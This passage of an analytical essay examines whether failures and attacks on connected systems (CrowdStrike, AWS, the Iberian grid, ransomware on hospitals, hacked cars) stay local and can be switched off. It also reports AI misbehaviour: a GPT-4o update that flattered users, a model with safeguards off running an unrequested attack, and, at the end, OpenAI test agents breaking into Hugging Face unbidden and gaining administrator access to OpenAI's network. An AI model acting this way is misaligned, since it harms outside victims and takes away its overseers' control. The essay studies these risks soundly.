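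### What the hospitals lost

Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to measure the CrowdStrike crash's effect on American hospitals in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They used scans of hospitals' internet-facing services, made before, during and after the crash, to look for services that had stopped responding. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that they found network disruptions at 759 hospitals, about a third of the 2,232 hospital networks they could observe. More than 200 of the 759 lost services that directly affect patients, such as health records, medical scans and fetal monitoring.

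The scans could not show whether a service that had stopped responding had been running Falcon, and CrowdStrike rejected the findings for that reason. Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time, which may account for some of the disruption. But the scans would have missed the many systems that hospitals keep off the public internet.

The study also does not establish whether any patient died or was injured, and better data might not settle that. Suppose the 759 hospitals normally have about 380 deaths a day in total. That number would vary by about 20 by chance, so an outage that killed 20 people would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Delayed harm is even harder to find. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled its non-urgent operations and appointments on Friday 19 July, so a tumour that a doctor would have found that day might have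 gone undetected for weeks. Researchers could follow the patients booked for that day and compare them with patients booked for the previous Friday.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Every machine that kept crashing still had the faulty CrowdStrike file on its disk. In a metastable failure, however, an overload keeps itself going after its trigger has ended, so there may be no fault left to find.

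Suppose an online service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief network fault stops it from answering. Each user's app waits a few seconds, then tries twice more, so 240 requests now arrive every second. Engineers repair the network, but the service can still handle only 100. Requests pile up in a queue, and by the time the service answers one, the app that sent it has stopped waiting. Every request still times out, so the apps keep repeating them and the service stays overloaded.

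The users are making no more requests than before, and every part of the system works, but the overload will continue until new requests fall below about 33 a second, since three times 33 is just under 100. The operators have to turn away roughly six users in ten, let the queue clear and then readmit them. They could avoid the problem by building a service that can handle 240 requests a second, but two thirds of its capacity would be idle on a normal day.

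Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a similar system, with a capacity of 35 requests per time step and a normal load of 30. Users repeated an unanswered request every four steps. After a small surge in demand, the service recovered by itself. After a larger one, the backlog grew without limit even though demand had returned to 30. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the fault to how the parts interact. The app tries again and the service works through its queue, which are both sensible reactions, but each makes things worse for the other. This is close to Leveson's point that an accident can happen with every part working as specified.

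They also found that a modest design change would prevent it, either making the apps wait longer after each failed attempt or having the service answer new requests before repeated ones. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service could get stuck, so engineers can look for the danger in advance.

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) read hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the overloads. Most outages of known length lasted for hours, and the longest lasted just over three days. Many reports were vague, so the classification took some judgement. *Formal Analysis of Metastable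 Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes these failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

Operators mostly run this risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers that handles nine in ten requests, the same database can support 3,000 requests a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

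Repairing the original fault does not end a metastable failure, but switching the system off often does, because a restart empties the queues. In more than 55 per cent of the cases that Huang and colleagues collected, engineers recovered by cutting the load directly, and in others they restarted machines. Switching the system off is therefore a better response than fixing the fault, provided that users can do without the service while the operators restart it.

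### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, in its northern Virginia region, computers could no longer find the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automation that keeps the service's addresses up to date. One program drew up plans, and three independent copies of a second program carried them out, so that work would continue if one copy failed. One copy fell unusually far behind and replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service. Perrow distrusted backups because they can cause failures, as these copies did by interfering with each other.

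The addresses disappeared at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2.25 a.m. That almost ended the outage for companies that only needed the database, but a second failure was beginning to affect those that needed to start new servers.

AWS manages its physical servers through a program that holds a kind of lease on each one and renews it every few minutes. Renewal requires the database, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours while it was down. When the database returned, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The failure fits the definition of metastable, though AWS's account does not use the word, because the overload continued after the database recovered.

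The engineers had no established procedure for this. After several other attempts, at 4.14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program. This emptied the queues, and the leases were back by 5.28 a.m. But the delay had created a backlog in the system that connects new servers to the network, and automatic health checks then began removing working equipment from service because its connections were not ready. Engineers had to switch off part of that automation too. AWS puts the end of the event at 2.20 p.m., so a fault that lasted about two and a half hours had caused about fourteen and a half hours of disruption.

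The failure did not stop servers that were already running, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. But the regions were less separate than they seemed. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world, because a defect sent part of their sign-in through Virginia.

Afterwards AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could correct it, which is the offline argument's own remedy.

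### The Iberian blackout

Failures can spread through an electricity grid, as they can through queues and timeouts in cloud services, but in a grid people have even less time to react. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in what investigators called the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that it was also the first caused by excessive voltage.

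ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel chaired by experts from two grid companies unaffected by the blackout. The panel attributes the blackout to several factors rather than a single fault: oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and rapid cuts in output and disconnections by generators in Spain.

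A generator disconnects automatically when the voltage gets too high, because staying connected could wreck it. But some generators also help hold the voltage down, so when they disconnect, the voltage rises further and pushes other generators over their limits. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it. Each plant that disconnected put itself into a safe state, but together they made the grid less safe, much as the robotaxis in Wuhan made the road less safe when they all stopped in it.

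In the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the first generators tripped at 12:32 p.m. and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, which was all the electricity their customers were using. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and intervened in that time. Automatic protection at the border then separated the peninsula from France, and the rest of Europe kept its power.

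Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A dead grid is hard to restart because most power stations need electricity to start up. Operators rebuilt the grid in pieces, beginning with power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without electricity.

The blackout affected more than 50 million people, so it was not local. News reports linked several deaths to it, including those of three members of a family in Galicia poisoned by generator fumes. It was still not catastrophic by the definition used here, largely because it lasted only 16 hours. A hospital with four days of diesel for its generator can easily get through a blackout of that length, but in a two-week blackout it would depend on fuel deliveries from depots whose pumps also need electricity. The danger of a cascade therefore depends on how long the restart takes compared with how long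 people's reserves last, as well as on how far the cascade spreads.

### Products built on the same AI model

Many companies build their products on AI models rented from a few developers. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that a minor defect in such a model can spread to every setting where people use it, so failures that look independent are connected. An attack that works on one product may work on the rest. They expect less severe risks where an AI system has few connections to anything else. They reason largely from other complex systems, such as power networks and financial markets, and do not measure how often AI products fail together.

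Some evidence comes from faults at AI developers. On 10 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system of OpenAI's servers cut many of them off from the network. This was an ordinary computer outage, but it affected more customers than usual. ChatGPT and the products of companies that rent OpenAI's models had errors for much of the day.

A fault in a model's behaviour is harder to notice than an outage. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used every week. The new version flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas and anger. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later. The company later wrote that its automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

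The correction was quick, and the old version was still available. Businesses that build on a rented model can often stay on a version labeled by date, so a bad update doesn't have to reach them all at once. They also keep that version's faults until the developer retires it.

Different models also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when the models came from different companies.

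Shared errors weaken a common safeguard, having a second model check the first. Suppose the first model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. A checker that misses one error in ten, whatever the question, lets one wrong answer through. If the checker makes half of the same errors as the first model, it lets at least five through. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that simpler AI systems oversee more capable ones, and how well this works depends on how much the two systems' errors overlap.

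None of this amounts to an AI equivalent of the CrowdStrike outage. A wrong answer from a chatbot usually harms only the person who acts on it, and a thousand such failures can each be local, like the wrong doses in the 500 clinics. The risk is more serious where the same model also acts, for example by changing prescriptions or moving money, and where no other system can take over the work. Companies seldom say which model a product uses, so a health ministry may be unable to find out how many of its hospitals would be affected if one model failed. A register of these dependencies would cost little relative to the value of the information.

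### Staged release

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It sent pattern files to everyone at once because they were meant to keep up with new attacks. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on Falcon, but this gave them no control over the pattern files. After July 2024 the company began releasing those in stages too, and let customers decide when and where to install them.

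Releasing an update in stages greatly limits the damage from this kind of fault. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the machines and the company had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the update, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company would almost certainly have noticed the crashes, because a crashed computer stops reporting.

Staging helps less when a fault shows up only in statistics. In the earlier example of a device that raised complications from 2 to 3 per cent, hospitals that pooled their records needed about 1,400 patients to detect the fault, however many hospitals used the device. Ten hospitals would take ten weeks to treat that many patients, compared with one week for a hundred. Staging helps mainly after the fault is detected, while people argue about what to do. If they take a month to stop using the device, the fault harms about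 58 more people if a hundred hospitals use it and about six if ten do.

For a staged release to catch a fault, the first users also have to dislike what they get, or at least show signs of being harmed by it. The trial of GPT-4o was a first stage, and it did not catch the model's flattery because people enjoy being flattered.

Delay can also do harm. If a security company waits a day before protecting everyone, most of its customers are exposed to a new attack for that day, and Wildavsky would count the break-ins it could have prevented. But a channel that reaches every customer within minutes is also valuable to attackers, who used a supplier's updates to spread the destructive program NotPetya in 2017.

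### More than one supplier

The faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and most organisations with Windows machines used a different security product. This unplanned diversity limited the damage.

If the 1,000 hospitals are split equally between two suppliers, each of which fails independently on 1 per cent of days, all 1,000 fail together on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But 500 of them fail on about two days in a hundred, twice as often as any failure happened before. The average number of hospitals failing per day stays at ten. Using two suppliers therefore replaces rare disasters with smaller, more frequent ones. This is worthwhile if the 500 working hospitals can treat some of the others' patients, and if 1,000 failures do more than twice the damage of 500.

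An individual hospital has less incentive to avoid the popular supplier. The hospital would have the same number of failures with either supplier, and the popular one may be cheaper and familiar to more job applicants. Buying from both protects the hospital only if each product can do the whole job alone, which means paying for two complete systems.

Two suppliers may also depend on the same third company. InfoQ (2025) reports that the AWS outage prompted discussions about adding redundancy, spreading systems over several regions and leaving the public cloud altogether. A firm that had moved its data to a second region would have fared well that night, unless it used Redshift and its sign-in still went through Virginia. The only sure way to find such a dependency is to disconnect the first region and see what stops working.

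### Getting the systems back

The best reply to worries about shared failures is that the systems recovered, and fairly soon.

| Failure | First stage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update | Faulty file available for 78 minutes | About 99 per cent of installations online after 11 days |
| AWS, northern Virginia | Original fault repaired in about 2.5 hours | Most services normal after about 14.5 hours; the last Redshift clusters after 28 |
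| Iberian grid | Collapse in about 90 seconds | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

In all three cases the harm lasted far longer than the event that started it, so premise 4 is false as a general rule for connected systems. The cases fit premise 5 better, because none of the failures did catastrophic damage and the organisations involved changed their equipment or procedures afterwards.

These systems recovered because something outside the failure still worked. IT staff had other computers on which to read the instructions, and Spain had neighbours with electricity. A failure that also disables the means of repair is much more dangerous. This happened to a small extent at AWS, where the missing addresses disabled some of the tools that engineers needed. They had to repair those tools before they could go further, and customers could not open a support case for almost three hours. Kolt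 and colleagues describe a larger version, in which a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes further power cuts.

Past recoveries are therefore reassuring only as long as the people who repair these systems do not come to depend on them. If AWS engineers had needed an AI model running on AWS to diagnose the fault, the repair would have taken much longer. Companies can check for this dependence by rehearsing a restart with their usual tools switched off. AWS is now building tests of how its server-management program recovers, the step for which its engineers had no procedure in October.

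## What malicious attackers change

Nobody intended the failures at AWS or on the Iberian grid, and nobody interfered with the repairs, so premise 7 of the offline argument, that nothing works against attempts to stop the system, held in both cases. The premise fails when an attacker wants the harm to continue and can hide the fault, restart the system or destroy the backups engineers need for the repair. Many people who see little danger in machines themselves accept this, but still expect the damage to stay local.

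### A bomb in a driverless car

Scott Fahlman took this position in the Metafact poll, in an answer that MacDonald reprints. His example was a self-driving car that carries a bomb into a crowd, so the attackers would not need a volunteer for a suicide mission. He worried more about nuclear weapons and pathogens designed with gene editing.

His example supports his conclusion because the size of the bomb limits the harm, and the car doesn't add to that harm. Attackers who wanted to bomb a hundred crowds would still need a hundred bombs. But a shortage of volunteers also limits such attacks, and driverless cars remove that limit. Someone who took control of cars already on the road would need neither bombs nor volunteers, and might reach every car that runs the same software.

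### Coincidences that an attacker can arrange

Safety engineers rely on several things seldom going wrong together. Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant rises dangerously once in ten years, and the equipment that should shut the plant down fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 10,000 years. An attacker can disable the shutdown equipment and then raise the pressure, so that figure doesn't measure the risk of an attack. Perrow explained that few chemical releases became another Bhopal because the other conditions for such a disaster were missing. This is less reassuring if an attacker can create those conditions deliberately.

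An attacker can also choose when to strike and how many targets to hit. Independent faults would almost never disable every hospital in a city on the same day, but an attacker can try to do so on a holiday weekend, when few IT staff are at work. Criminals seeking a ransom have a reason to destroy backups, since a hospital that can restore its records the same day has little reason to pay.

But attackers seldom know a system as well as its operators do. They cannot rehearse on the real system, and every trial may expose them. Perrow's interactive complexity can surprise them too, as it did in two attacks in 2017.

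### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, attackers released a destructive program, NotPetya, through the updates of an accounting product widely used in Ukraine. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have recovered victims' files. Within hours it had spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, and it even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost important clinical systems for about a week.

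The Danish company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container freight, lost almost all of its network. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while handling about 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. Greenberg reported that the company kept about 150 copies of the data that determine who may use which part of its network. The copies backed each other up, which protected the company if one or two servers broke down. But NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Staff carried the data to England and rebuilt the network from it.

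NotPetya therefore violated premises 4 and 6, since the harm spread by itself and many companies' systems failed at once. Premise 5, that people can repair the damage, held. If the attackers meant to harm only Ukraine, they failed to keep the attack local. It was probably the most expensive cyberattack in history, but investigators have not linked any deaths to it.

### The safety controllers at a Saudi plant

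Later that summer, investigators found that attackers had reached the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant. They monitor conditions such as pressure and temperature, and automatically shut equipment down if a reading becomes dangerous, which is the offline argument's remedy.

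On 4 August 2017, an error in the attackers' program caused controllers to detect a fault and shut down part of the plant, as the designers intended a faulty controller to do. Nobody was hurt. The shutdown led investigators to examine the controllers, where they found the attackers' software. In an indictment made public in 2022, American prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute and said that the attack could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

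A controller had already caused a shutdown that June. According to Blake Sobczak's 2019 account in E&E News, the manufacturer examined the controller and concluded that the problem was mechanical, so the plant restarted with the attackers still in its network. The makers of the Therac-25 had made a similar mistake when they blamed a switch. People tend to look for an ordinary fault first, which is usually the right approach.

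The case supports both sides. The safe state worked even against people trying to defeat it, and the harm was a few days of lost production. But it worked because the attackers made a mistake. Without that mistake, the operators would have had a shutdown system that looked healthy but might not have responded in an emergency. Nobody outside the group knows whether it intended to cause a disaster or only wanted the ability to cause one.

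### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Hospitals provide much more evidence, because criminals attack them often. In a ransomware attack, criminals scramble a victim's files and demand money to restore them. Statistical evidence suggests that patients had been dying from such attacks for years by November 2023, when one hit a chain of 30 American hospitals. At the time, the security analyst Brett Callow said that nobody appeared to have died yet and that this was "partly due to luck" (ABC News' *Ransomware attack prompts multistate hospital chain to divert some emergency room patients*).

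Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, compared American hospitals that suffered ransomware attacks with hospitals that did not. An earlier working-paper version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes the data, which cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, matched to the insurance records of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65.

The researchers concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because a hospital under attack can turn new patients away. They compared these patients with others who had arrived in the previous five weeks and already left. Patients still in bed on any given day tend to be sicker, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state and subtracted the result:

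effect = (death rate of those still in − death rate of those who had left, at attacked hospitals) − (the same difference at other hospitals).

Neprash and colleagues estimate in their appendix that the attacks raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points from a normal 3.74 per cent, an increase of about a third. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. When the researchers used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison, the estimate was 1.40 points. Adjusting for the patients' age, illnesses and treatment barely changed the estimate.

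Without the two largest attacks, the main estimate falls to 1.15 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The working paper, which used a broader comparison group, found only 0.77 points and no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may therefore have hastened some deaths by only days or weeks, or delayed the discharge of dying patients, who then died in hospital instead of at home.

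SecureWorld (2024) reports that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. This range matches the working paper's estimates if about 5,500 patients were in hospital when the attacks began. With that many patients, the published estimates would imply roughly 70 to 77 deaths. Doctors could hardly have identified these deaths individually, because most of the patients who died during an attack would have died anyway.

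The harm mostly stayed at the attacked hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the death rate among their own patients did not rise noticeably.

If attackers disabled 100 hospitals at once, with 200 patients in each, the published estimate would imply about 250 extra deaths, or about 1/200 of the 50,000 deaths in the earlier example of a provincial disaster. The estimate might be too high for younger patients. It might also be far too low, because it leaves out people who need a hospital after the attack begins, and they might have no working hospital nearby.

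### One laboratory and one payments company

Attackers can affect many hospitals by disabling a company that serves them all. On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which analyses blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. The trusts could not match blood to patients, so they gave type O, which is safe for almost everyone. This contributed to a national shortage of type O blood that continued after the laboratory's computers were working again.

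The hospitals kept running because other laboratories helped for about three months. Estimates of the harm changed as staff reviewed cases. The local health authority had recorded no severe harm by November 2024, but Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported two severe cases two months later. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) later reported 170 cases of harm, one severe and 14 moderate.

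One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first death that health officials publicly linked to a cyberattack. The officials confirmed the link a year after the attack.

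Change Healthcare, an American company owned by UnitedHealth, handled about 15 billion health care transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. After criminals attacked Change Healthcare's systems in February 2024, UnitedHealth disconnected them to contain the intrusion. Pharmacies across the country could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals and doctors went unpaid. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care.

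Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told the Senate that the attack had also locked backup systems, which slowed the recovery. The company paid a $22 million ransom and lent providers billions of dollars. Pharmacy services largely returned within weeks, but some other services took months. Disconnecting Change Healthcare probably protected other networks, but it also stopped the payments.

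The data theft cannot be undone in either case. The criminals took data on about 190 million people from Change Healthcare, and a second group demanded more money after the ransom was paid. In London, identifying the stolen data took until November 2025, according to NHS South East London's *Synnovis cyberattack update, 10 November 2025* (2025), and each health organisation then had to assess the risk to its own patients.

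### Attacks on health care in 2026

Cyberattacks on hospitals continued in 2026. The US Health Management Academy counted more than 65 that disrupted American patients' care between January 2022 and September 2026 (The National, *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?*, 2026). The true number is probably higher because hospitals do not report every incident to the federal government (Van Alstin, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, 2026).

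In February the University of Mississippi Medical Center closed all 35 of its clinics after a ransomware attack and shut down its whole computer network as a precaution. Emergency rooms stayed open and doctors worked on paper, as they had practised. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes John Riggi of the American Hospital Association, who warned that the next hospital in a rural area may be more than 100 miles away. Rural areas may therefore lack the neighbouring hospitals that took in displaced patients in the ransomware study.

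The University of New Mexico's hospitals recovered much faster from an attack in October. Staff noticed the intrusion at about 11.30 a.m. and were told to unplug their computers about 40 minutes later. The hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere and cancelled that day's clinics, but planned to see patients as usual the next day, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). Early detection and a prompt shutdown may well have helped, but the public does not yet know how much damage the attackers could have done.

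A hospital in Brockton, Massachusetts, expected to work on paper for weeks after a cyberattack in April. The group that reportedly claimed responsibility has a tool that can permanently destroy files, so victims cannot recover them even if they pay a ransom, according to a security company cited in *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare* (Hughes, 2026). Nobody has said whether the group used the tool in Brockton.

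Some attackers wanted only to cause damage. On 11 March they wiped data from thousands of devices at Stryker, a large American maker of implants and surgical equipment, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. A group linked to Iran claimed responsibility and called the attack revenge for a strike on an Iranian girls' school. The attack stopped Stryker from taking electronic orders and disrupted its production and shipping worldwide. Some patients waiting for personalised implants had their operations rescheduled, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). The company was fully operational again about a month later (MedTech Dive, 2026).

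Stryker's devices in hospitals kept working. According to the company, they ran independently of its office network, and its surgical robot had no network connection at all, so an attacker could not disable the devices by disabling the company's office network.

That autumn, attackers reached the French national blood service's cold-storage rooms through a supplier and raised the temperature limits dangerously high. NPR's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) reports that staff noticed in time to save the blood and that the culprit was unknown. In October, attackers had done the same to more than 700 French supermarkets, trying to spoil tonnes of food. A blood service cannot replace its stock as quickly as a supermarket can, so how soon staff noticed the attack mattered more than how soon they could reset the refrigerators.

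### Disabled cars in Manhattan

No attacker has yet disabled a large fleet of cars, so the evidence comes from demonstrations and models. In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep from miles away and made it lose speed on a motorway while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days and sent owners a software update on a USB stick. The cars' mobile network also blocked the researchers' route, which protected owners who never installed the update. The company knew of no injuries. The flaw was corrected before any criminal used it, but it had exposed more than a million cars.

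Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, asked what would happen if an attacker suddenly stopped many cars in traffic. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if they are so close together that no other car can weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set the necessary gap at 14 metres, measured between the cars' centres. On a road with several lanes, the probability of a complete blockage is

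P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ),

where s is the 14-metre gap, L the length of the road, ℓ the number of lanes and ρ the number of stopped cars per kilometre of lane.

On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other. Each pair has about a 2.8 per cent chance of being close enough to block the road, and the formula gives about a 64 per cent chance that at least one pair blocks it. With a third lane, three cars have to line up, and the chance falls to about 15 per cent.

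Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95 per cent of the street network stayed open, although in one simulation that many stopped cars blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in a neighbourhood south of Central Park. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, or about 30 per cent of the cars on the road in moderate traffic, the network broke into separate pieces, and many intersections lost access to hospitals and fire stations.

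Four manufacturers each accounted for about a tenth of the cars registered in New York State. In the model, an attacker who stopped all of one manufacturer's cars during rush hour would have a more than 40 per cent chance of splitting the city. Stopping two manufacturers' cars would raise the chance above 95 per cent.

These results assume that the attacker can reach every car of a given make, that all of them stop at once in random positions, and that nobody moves them. In practice, many older cars have no internet connection, and people would soon start pushing cars aside. But the model could also understate the disruption, because it counts only roads that stopped cars block completely and leaves out the traffic jams that spread from them, which *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) simulated. For now, robotaxis alone are too few to cause this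 much disruption. Waymo's 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars across all its cities, and even if every one of them had stopped in Manhattan, most streets would have stayed open.

A gridlocked city would harm mainly people who needed an ambulance or a fire engine that day, and it would recover as crews cleared the streets. The damage would be regional in a bad case, and catastrophic only if it coincided with something else, such as a large fire. Vivek and colleagues suggest applying the principle that protected Stryker's devices by dividing the cars among 20 separate networks, so that one intrusion could stop at most 5 per cent of them. The chance that the stopped cars would split the city would then be below 10 per cent.

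### AI on both sides

AI is making skilled attacks easier to carry out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend for autonomous cyber capability.

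The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed a simulated attack through a supplier's software in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for that attack, which is a separate problem. The result means that a human attacker who obtained a model without safeguards could use it to do work that used to require a skilled team.

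Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Before offering Mythos Preview more broadly, Anthropic gave it to companies that maintain widely used software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, because earlier automated tools for finding flaws helped defenders at least as much. A software company can also test its own code before anyone else sees it.

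But a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and medical organisations can be slow to do so. More than 100 were still using Epic's old sepsis model three years after its replacement. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are unprotected when a supplier publishes a repair, and that number halves every 30 days. Attackers who need six months to exploit the flaw will find about 16 unprotected hospitals. If AI lets them do it in three days, they will find about 930. The attackers would gain even if AI had helped the supplier write the repair in an hour. If the number halved every day instead, 125 hospitals would still be unprotected after three days. Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders therefore depends heavily on how fast ordinary customers install repairs, which AI companies do not control.

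### Why no cyberattack has killed thousands

One argument that the damage will stay local is that no cyberattack has yet caused mass death, even though several states have had the skill to cause it and have sometimes been at war. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but operators drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. Attackers find complex systems as difficult as everyone else does, and workers on site often find another way to keep things running.

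The record is good evidence about the kinds of attacks people have already tried, but weaker evidence about attackers with much better tools and about countries that have since laid off the people who could operate a substation by hand.

Most criminals also want payment, so they need their victims to survive, and killing many people would bring far more police after them. This probably explains why ransomware groups restore files at all. Qilin told the BBC that it was sorry for the harm in London, but said it was "not to blame" and claimed a political motive. The attackers behind NotPetya, Petro Rabigh and Stryker, however, were not after money. Governments hold back partly because they fear retaliation, and they could hold back less during a war.

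If the harm stays small because of attackers' motives, the reassurance comes more from politics and policing than from the ability to switch machines off. Fahlman may still be right that the damage would be localised, but his argument would have to include an estimate of what attackers want.

### Evidence that would change minds

An attack that killed thousands would refute Fahlman's view, but people can look for earlier signs that it is wrong. One would be an attack that kept a region's hospitals or electricity offline longer than their reserves lasted, even if few people died. Another would be finding intruders in the safety equipment of many plants at once. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute would be more informative if models had to overcome active defenders and the separate safety controllers that protect real plants.

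People who fear a catastrophe should worry less if hospitals and power companies can show that they recover quickly from deliberate destruction. A hospital group could wipe a test version of its systems, including the usual backups, and measure how long its staff took to rebuild everything from an offline copy. If most groups needed only two or three days, attackers would have much less power over them. Companies would have to repeat the test without their usual suppliers, since an attacker might disable those too.

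Researchers could also extend the ransomware study to attacks since 2021 and to patients of all ages. If the number of extra deaths fell as hospitals practised working on paper, that would support the view that people adapt. Researchers should separately analyse attacks that hit several neighbouring hospitals at once. If patients died much more often in those attacks, that would suggest the totals so far have been small largely because neighbouring hospitals still had working computers.

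## Whether AI agents have been stopped and their effects undone

People planned and directed the attacks on hospitals and power grids. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, though no one had told them to. This and similar incidents test two premises of the offline argument on systems that can act on networks by themselves: that someone is able and willing to stop the system (premise 2), and that nothing hinders stopping it (premise 7).

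### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on those models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed and cut off their access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose system it was.

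The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI received a security alert about unusual activity in its own network. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI announced its involvement a day later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face recognised the attack within about two days but could only protect its own machines. OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not know it needed to. The agents therefore kept running for six days after Hugging Face shut them out, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

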